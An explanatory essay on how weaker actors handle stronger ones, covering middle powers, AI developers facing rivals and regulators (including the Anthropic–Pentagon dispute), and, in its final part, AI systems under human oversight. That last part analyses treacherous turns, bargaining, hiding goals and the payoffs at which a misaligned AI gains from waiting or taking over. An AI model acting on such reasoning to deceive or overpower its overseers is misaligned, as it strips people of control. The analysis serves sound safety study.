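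A cruder safeguard would give allies the means to destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew their access to AI, but Washington is very unlikely to agree while it has other choices. Middle powers could more realistically begin by asking to see the rules governing the American government's AI systems and pressing for military AI that obeys international law.

### Which options would still work against a dominant leader?

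| Option | Does it work if the leader gains a decisive advantage? | Does it provoke retaliation? | Does it need others to join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise in part of the supply chain | No, once the leader can replace the supplier | Yes, if the state threatens to withhold supplies | No |
| Align with a superpower | Only if the patron wins and keeps its promises | Possibly from the other superpower | Only the patron |
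| Join a prevention coalition | No, it has to prevent the advantage | Almost certainly | Yes, a large group |
| Share costs and sovereignty | Probably not | Not much, unless the group restricts American companies | Yes, a few trusted partners |
| Hedge or stay ambiguous | No, the leader no longer has to compete for support | Sometimes | No, but it needs rival suppliers |
| Compete in deployment | Only while the leader allows access | Rarely | No |
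| Demand a say in AI design | Yes, if the leader can't remove the restrictions | Not for modest requests, but very likely for kill switches | Usually, since most states have little leverage alone |

A government that doubts anyone will gain a decisive advantage can focus on deployment and hedging, which need few partners and rarely anger a superpower. One that expects such an advantage within a few years should use its leverage now, while the leader still needs its chips, customers or bases. It should ask for restrictions on how the leader's systems may treat other countries. Preferably, it should ask jointly with other suppliers, because Washington could more easily replace or punish one supplier than all of them.

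## How should an AI developer deal with a stronger firm or government?

A bigger firm can undercut an AI developer's prices, and a government can ban the developer's products or scare away its customers. Staying small can protect a developer from a bigger firm, but growing quickly may be safer against a regulator, because officials find popular products harder to ban.

### Staying too small to fight

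*Judo Economics* (Gelman and Salop, 1983) explains how a new company can survive against a dominant one by limiting how much it can sell. If the new company can serve only a few customers, the dominant one may lose less by giving up those customers than by cutting its price for everyone.

Suppose 100 buyers each want one unit and will pay at most 10. They prefer the incumbent if prices are equal, and neither company has production costs. The entrant announces a price p and a limit of k units. The incumbent can match that price and keep every buyer, which brings in 100p. Or it can charge 10 and sell only to the buyers the entrant can't serve, which brings in 10(100 − k). It will tolerate the entrant if

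10(100 − k) ≥ 100p

The entrant can therefore charge at most 10 − k/10.

| Entrant's limit | Highest price the incumbent will tolerate | Entrant's revenue | Incumbent's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 8 | 160 | 800 |
| 50 units | 5 | 250 | 500 |
| 80 units | 2 | 160 | 200 |
| 100 units | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entrant does best by limiting itself to 50 units at a price of 5. At exactly 5 the incumbent earns 500 either way, so the entrant would charge slightly less to be safe. Gelman and Salop add that the entrant can earn more by selling coupons for its scarce cheap units. If the entrant has higher production costs, the incumbent will serve the coupon holders itself at the discount price.

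The incumbent has to believe that the entrant will keep to its limit. If it expects the entrant to spend this year's revenue on expanding next year, it has a reason to fight now. This is a smaller version of the same commitment problem.

A small AI developer's limited supply of chips gives it one advantage, because a leader can lose only a few customers to it. If the developer sells a cheap model to hospitals in one country, the leader would lose far more by cutting its prices worldwide than by losing those hospitals. But the leader could offer a discount to those hospitals alone, and then the developer's small size wouldn't protect it. The leader could also hire away the developer's researchers, or cut off its access to a model that its product relies on.

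The example also assumes the two products stay equally good. Suppose the leader's research compounds until buyers would pay up to 20 for its model, but still only 10 for the entrant's. The leader can now win every buyer while charging 10 more than the entrant, so it loses less by fighting. The entrant's best limit falls to 25 units, still at a price of 5, and its revenue halves to 125. If the leader's model becomes worth 40, the entrant's revenue falls to about 62. If the models stay equally good but each customer is worth an extra 10 to the leader later, perhaps because customers' payments fund research, the entrant's best limit also falls to 25.

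Judo economics may let a small developer stay profitable alongside a leader, but it offers no way to catch up. A developer that hopes to eventually overtake the leader needs some other reason to think its odds will improve.

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't promise to stay small, because anyone with enough chips can then run a copy. Suppose the model worth 10 becomes free. A leader whose model is worth 20 must cut its price to 10 to keep all 100 buyers, so its revenue falls from 2,000 to 1,000. The developer earns nothing from giving the model away, so it has to profit in some other way, such as by running the model for customers. Driving the developer out of business wouldn't undo the release, though the leader may still want to prevent the next one.

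### Growing too big to ban

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) studies companies for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. Such companies operate in legal grey areas, mobilise their users for political support, and try to grow "too big to ban". The strategy suits well-funded businesses that can expand fast. Uber rallied its riders and drivers against local transport rules. Tesla went public with a plan to sell cars directly to customers, which meant fighting state laws that protected dealers.

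Suppose a city's politicians gain 10 points from banning a service but lose 1 point for every 100,000 users the ban angers. A ban is worthwhile to them only while the service has fewer than 1 million users. A company that adds 200,000 users a month therefore has to avoid a ban for about its first five months.

The results of fighting a government's rules can be hard to predict. In 2016 Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a referendum in Austin, Texas, to overturn the city's rules on background checks for drivers. They lost and stopped operating there. A year later the state legislature replaced the city's rules with looser ones, which gave the companies most of what they wanted, and both came back.

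A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, describes the strategy as an attempt to dismantle, weaken or exploit gaps in existing regulation. The legal scholar Abbey Stemler has described platform companies' advocacy as a threat to deliberative democracy. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) is more sympathetic and argues that rule-breaking by such companies offers overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback. That defence is strongest when the old rules mainly protect established businesses and the people at risk are the service's own users. Users' satisfaction with a product is weak evidence that it is safe for everyone else. For example, an AI model that helped criminals attack hospitals could be very popular with people who use it to write code.

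Popularity also protects a developer less when the government is its customer, because officials can stop buying a product without taking it away from voters.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for military work had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, and Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used its model, Claude.

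In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but wanted assurances on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first, and that existing surveillance law wasn't written for what AI makes possible. The Pentagon refused to give any supplier a veto over its operations. Emil Michael, its technology chief, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call them in real time if they needed an exception.

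On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude both as a security risk and as essential to national security. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

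On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even non-military business. In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The day after Hegseth made the designation final, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

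Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures before her on 26 March, but the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges thought a fairly limited financial risk to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of military AI purchasing during a war.

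On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a proper hearing beforehand. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo, and its lawyers had since abandoned the memo's main claim, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. Lin blocked the measures permanently but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

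On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation, two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the law in this case covers any person who may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motives. It also found no retaliation, because the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of public advocacy and broke with it only over the contract. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts, like the sabotage listed beside it in the law.

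On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said Anthropic's restrictions ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader description than the one in the court record. The appeals case was still open in late November.

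### Was the refusal worth it?

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50 to 100 per cent. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it, worried about the designation. By October it said the blacklisting had already cost it billions in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Anthropic had a legal interest in giving high figures, but one partner was worried enough to switch to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract.

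Anthropic kept growing after the Pentagon excluded it. The appeals court noted reports that its value had since passed $900 billion, and in November it went public at almost $2 trillion. The designation didn't cripple the company, but Lin's orders had blocked the broadest measures since March, so this growth doesn't show that the original threat was harmless.

Anthropic kept its two limits and won protection from the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott. But it didn't persuade the Pentagon to accept the limits, and contractors still can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The Pentagon also used Anthropic's models to support operations against Iran even after Anthropic refused to drop the limits and the talks collapsed, according to the CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites.

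A developer in a similar dispute should remember that a government may have several laws to choose from. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the government "only had to win once". Suppose a developer faces two orders and would lose a total of $3 billion if either or both survived in court. If it has a 60 per cent chance of defeating each order, and the cases are independent, it has only a 36 per cent chance of defeating both, and its expected loss is $1.9 billion. If it faced just one order, the expected loss would be $1.2 billion. Anthropic lost one of its two cases, but the designation that survived is much narrower than what Trump and Hegseth first announced.

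Anthropic would probably have kept its contract if it had accepted Hegseth's terms. Hegseth implied in his ultimatum that accepting would also spare the company punishment. Lin read a later government filing as conceding that it would not have, since the government's lawyers argued there that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. But they made that argument months afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February.

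It would also have meant agreeing in advance to any use that was lawful then or became lawful later. Sechser's point about fear of further demands applies here, because a company that drops its most important limits under threat has little reason to think the threats will stop.

OpenAI was more accommodating and reached a deal with the Pentagon. In July it said that its contracts don't allow mass domestic surveillance or the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those terms are as strong as they sound, OpenAI got roughly what Anthropic wanted without being blacklisted. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor just after the government had cut off his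 own company. The Pentagon may also have been more flexible because it had just fallen out with Anthropic, in which case OpenAI benefited from Anthropic's refusal.

Publicity both hurt and helped Anthropic. The private negotiations stayed respectful, and Lin concluded that the government was punishing the company for taking the dispute public. But speaking publicly also gave Anthropic its strongest claim in California, because the First Amendment protects criticism of the government much better than it protects a bargaining position.

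Other developers now face a stronger government than Anthropic did. National Law Review warns that, under the appeals ruling, officials could designate a software company merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay. Lin also found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. A government with that aim may punish one supplier more harshly than the dispute justifies, to discourage other suppliers.

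Anthropic could refuse because it had many other customers and a product the government wanted. In April, while the dispute was in court, White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, its new model for finding security flaws. A small developer that earned most of its income from defence contracts would have had neither advantage. It would usually do better to negotiate its limits privately before signing, and to withdraw quietly if it couldn't get them.

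### Open refusal and hidden resistance

Anthropic turned down a contract, argued in public and went to court. A developer can also lobby for a different law, leave a market, or change its product to satisfy a regulator. When Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023, OpenAI added privacy information and age checks, and ChatGPT was available again in about four weeks. In all these cases, the government knows what the developer is doing and can respond.

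A firm that hides its conduct from a regulator takes away the regulator's ability to object to it. Uber campaigned openly against local transport rules, which gave officials and voters a chance to disagree. But it also used a program called Greyball to identify inspectors and show them a fake version of its app, which made it harder for officials to find out whether Uber was obeying the law.

An AI developer might similarly hide a failed safety test or a serious accident. Keeping an unreleased model private is different, because companies have ordinary commercial reasons to do so and can still answer a regulator's questions truthfully.

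A developer can profit from hiding test results while leaving the public much worse off. Suppose it would earn $100 million by releasing a model, and its undisclosed tests suggest a 2 per cent chance of an accident that would cost other people $10 billion. The expected harm is $200 million. If the regulator has a 10 per cent chance of discovering the tests and would then impose a $500 million fine, the expected fine is only $50 million. The developer therefore gains $50 million on average by hiding the results. The fine would have to exceed $1 billion to remove the incentive.

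The people who would suffer the accident have no say in that decision, and the regulator can't protect them from a danger it doesn't know about. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The deception worked for years, while people near busy roads breathed the pollution, and it eventually cost the company more than €30 billion.

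Concealment also hurts honest developers. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a stronger side that can't tell who is arming sometimes attacks states that aren't arming. A regulator that catches one company hiding test results has reason to distrust the others, and may impose delays or bans on developers that told the truth.

The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic might quietly build its own moral judgements into a model and that the military would discover them in the middle of an operation. Lin found nothing in the record to support this fear. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new version of Claude before approving it, and Anthropic didn't run or supervise those tests. A developer that plans to refuse some of a government's requests openly should welcome such testing, because it helps to show that the company isn't also resisting in secret.

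## Does the reasoning carry over to AI systems under human oversight?

Models of bargaining and waiting can describe an AI system only if it has lasting goals that conflict with its overseers' goals, can predict how people will respond to it, and has some chance of getting its way. A chatbot that merely makes mistakes doesn't meet these conditions. In tests, some current AI systems have deceived people or resisted changes to their goals, but that doesn't show that any of them has a long-term plan or the power to carry one out. These models therefore apply mostly to systems that don't exist yet. They are useful mainly to overseers, who can change much of what such a system would gain or lose.

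### Bargaining with an equal, or waiting for strength

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model to humanity and AI of roughly human ability. Both sides should prefer a deal to a war, but Goldstein thinks they might fight anyway, for the same reasons states do.

One reason is poor information about who would win a conflict. Scores on multiple-choice tests do little to predict the outcome, nobody has fought such a war, weapons that kill people may do nothing to software, and researchers can't fully explain how AI systems reach their decisions. Goldstein expects the two sides to estimate the odds differently, which doesn't follow from uncertainty alone. They may analyse evidence differently, and people who think of AI as a docile tool may see nothing to negotiate about.

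The other difficulty is making credible promises. AI would probably keep getting stronger, perhaps suddenly, so people would have a reason to attack early and the AI would have a reason to strike before they did. Some possible settlements would also change the balance of power, for example by weakening an AI that accepted an off switch or strengthening one that won the right to improve itself.

Goldstein adds that such a war would be hard to limit. States spare each other's cities partly because both have cities to lose, but an AI might have no civilians or territory. He suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, so that a war could stop at its border. That seems a large risk to take for a border, since it would also give a possible enemy a base.

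*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from Bostrom's 2014 book, describes a different danger, in which a misaligned AI cooperates while it is weak and even behaves better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough to prevail, it turns on people without warning, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. There is no negotiation to break down, because people don't know they have a rival.

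If he is right, good behaviour is weak evidence of good intentions, much as it is for Yoder's rising states. Suppose overseers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a system has hostile goals, and a harmless system would always pass their tests. If a hostile system would pass 95 per cent of the time, a pass lowers their estimate of that chance only to 9.5 per cent. If it would pass just 20 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the estimate to about 2 per cent.

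A treacherous turn doesn't require a plan made in advance. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers and earns money until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. An inspector who looked for a hidden plan before then would not find one.

| | Goldstein's war | Bostrom's treacherous turn |
|---|---|---|
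| How strong is the AI? | About as strong as humanity | Strong enough to prevail |
| What do people believe? | They have a rival, but they may misjudge its strength | The AI is on their side |
| Why does cooperation end? | The sides disagree about the odds or can't trust a deal | The AI can get more without cooperating |

Both accounts could be true of the same system at different times. *Treacherous Turn*, a page on the Alignment Forum, explains that an agent may prefer trade and coordination until it can take what it wants by force.

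### Jumps, successors and promises

Gradual growth in AI power favours bargaining. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational rivals can often avoid war by adjusting their deal as power gradually shifts, although Krainin's argument about slow shifts is a reason for caution. Gradual growth would also give overseers more time to notice a problem. A system of middling strength might overestimate its chances against them, and its failure would give them a warning that they might not get if AI power jumped suddenly.

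The accounts also depend on whether the AI expects its overseers to replace it. A challenger whose odds of success stay constant has no reason to wait for a better moment, and a trained model's odds may never improve. But Bostrom points out that an AI might not mind being terminated if it expected its developers to give the next system similar goals.

Suppose a system has a 5 per cent chance of prevailing now and its successor will have a 60 per cent chance. Prevailing is worth 100 to the system, any other outcome is worth nothing, and a failed attempt would ruin the successor's chances. Acting now is worth 5. Waiting is worth more if the successor has at least a 9 per cent chance of sharing the system's goals.

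Overseers who replace their systems often but train them all the same way may therefore leave the reason for waiting in place. They can remove it by changing the successors' goals, but the present system might then gamble because it would have nothing to lose. To prevent that, the overseers could offer the system a peaceful outcome that it values at more than 5.

An offer to reward an AI for honesty has to be credible, because an AI that admits to conflicting goals gives its overseers a reason to retrain it. Suppose keeping quiet gives the AI a 20 per cent chance of an outcome worth 100, for an expected value of 20. Its overseers offer something worth 30, such as computing time for its own projects, if it tells them the truth. Accepting is the better choice only if the AI sees more than a two-thirds chance that they will keep their word. If better tests cut the expected value of silence to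 10, anything above a one-third chance is enough. So the better overseers are at finding hidden goals, the less an AI has to trust them for honesty to be its best choice.

### Would legal rights make peace more attractive?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose using the law to make human promises credible. They model people and a moderately powerful, misaligned AI as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

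| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Salib and Goldstein argue that existing law makes this outcome likely because it treats AI as property. A company whose system shares 40 per cent of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The company gets the benefit, while everyone is exposed to the AI's resistance. Threatening the AI with punishment won't help if it already expects its owner to shut it down.

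A legal right not to be shut down might not help either. With the payoffs above, people could control the AI but treat it well enough that obeying was worth 1,500 to it. They would keep 3,500, and neither side would want to act differently. But if attacking a passive rival were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI. They would then have less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone, and if they did leave it alone, it would attack. People would also lose something whenever they respected such a right, so the AI would expect them to abandon it eventually.

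Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Courts could enforce an exchange of computing time for a vaccine design, but not an AI's contractual promise not to overthrow humanity, because the courts might not survive a breach. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful attack.

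That calculation gives distant trades the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just increase the number of trades required. But if each trade counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300. Peace would then require trades worth more than 50 each, or a much smaller discount. The result is therefore less secure than it looks, although the numbers are only illustrative and real trades might be that valuable.

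Trade also doesn't remove the danger of mutual attack. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000 to each side, neither should risk trading unless it thinks there is at least an even chance that the other will trade too. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AI systems rights could help by showing that people intend to cooperate.

People would also need something to sell. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 for a tax return she could do herself in half an hour, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI that was better than people at everything might similarly hire them to maintain its servers, so that it could use its scarce chips for other work. But if it were short of energy, which people need to survive, it might do better without them. Bostrom's account applies once people have nothing to offer, or once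 an AI can win while losing almost nothing, and Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails in those cases.

An AI with property might use it to become more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons, and oppose giving them rights to privacy or unlimited copying. They argue that in their model a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so granting rights makes conflict less likely and at worst postpones it. They concede that a later war might be worse. If overseers could have kept control without granting rights, postponing the conflict by granting them might be a serious mistake.

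The payoffs also give the AI the same prospects as people, but a weak AI would probably lose a conflict. If its chance of winning the 5,000 were only 1 per cent, attacking would be worth 50. Any reliable benefit larger than that would make peace the better choice, even if people kept the power to shut the system down. Overseers can therefore make peace worthwhile for a weak system with a much smaller benefit than a strong one would need.

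### A takeover that always succeeds

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, looks at the choice from the AI's side. The system earns one unit of reward at each step until people shut it down. It can cooperate and accept that risk, or pay a one-time cost C to take over and remove it. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown at each step, the two choices are worth:

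Cooperation: 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50.25

Takeover: 0.99 / (1 − 0.99) − C = 99 − C

Takeover is the better choice if it costs less than 48.75. But Saklakov assumes that it always succeeds, so the result doesn't show what a weak challenger should do. If a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown, a system with a 10 per cent chance of success could expect at most 9.9 from trying, about a fifth of what it would get by cooperating. Even if trying had no cost, the system would need about a 51 per cent chance of success to do as well as it would by cooperating.

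| Risk of shutdown at each step | Value of cooperating | Highest cost at which a certain takeover pays | Lowest chance of success at which a costless attempt pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 8.0 | 92% |
| 1% | 50.25 | 48.75 | 51% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 89.8 | 9% |

A system that expects people to shut it down soon has much more reason to gamble on a takeover. That doesn't mean overseers should give up the power to shut it down, since that power also makes a takeover less likely to succeed. In the model, the risk of shutdown is the same however well the system behaves, but if overseers used shutdown mainly to punish misconduct, the system would gain more by behaving well.

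Saklakov finds that the system should either take over at once or never. This follows from the assumption that its chances of success don't change, and Saklakov notes that the analysis would be more complex if the system became more capable over time. If its chances grew, it might have a reason to wait, as in Bostrom's account, but the model can't be used to work out how long.

Saklakov also argues that if people know a takeover would benefit the AI, they will try to shut it down first, so peace can't last. In Bostrom's scenario, the overseers don't know this and leave the system running. Better information about a system's goals could therefore bring a confrontation forward to a time when people would still win easily, which is much better for them than a surprise later.

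The most direct remedy is to change what the system values. Saklakov cites earlier theorems showing that an agent does best by avoiding shutdown for almost any randomly chosen goal, but developers don't choose goals at random. Saklakov models an aligned system as one that receives an enormous penalty for harming or overpowering people, so it never gains by taking over.

The system's aversion to takeover needn't be infinite, but how strong it must be depends on the system's patience. In the main example, an aversion worth 49 units of reward is enough to prevent a takeover that would otherwise carry no penalty. If the discount factor rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the aversion has to be worth about 908 units. Overseers could instead try to build systems that care less about the distant future, but such systems might be worse at long projects, which are some of the most valuable work developers want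 from AI.
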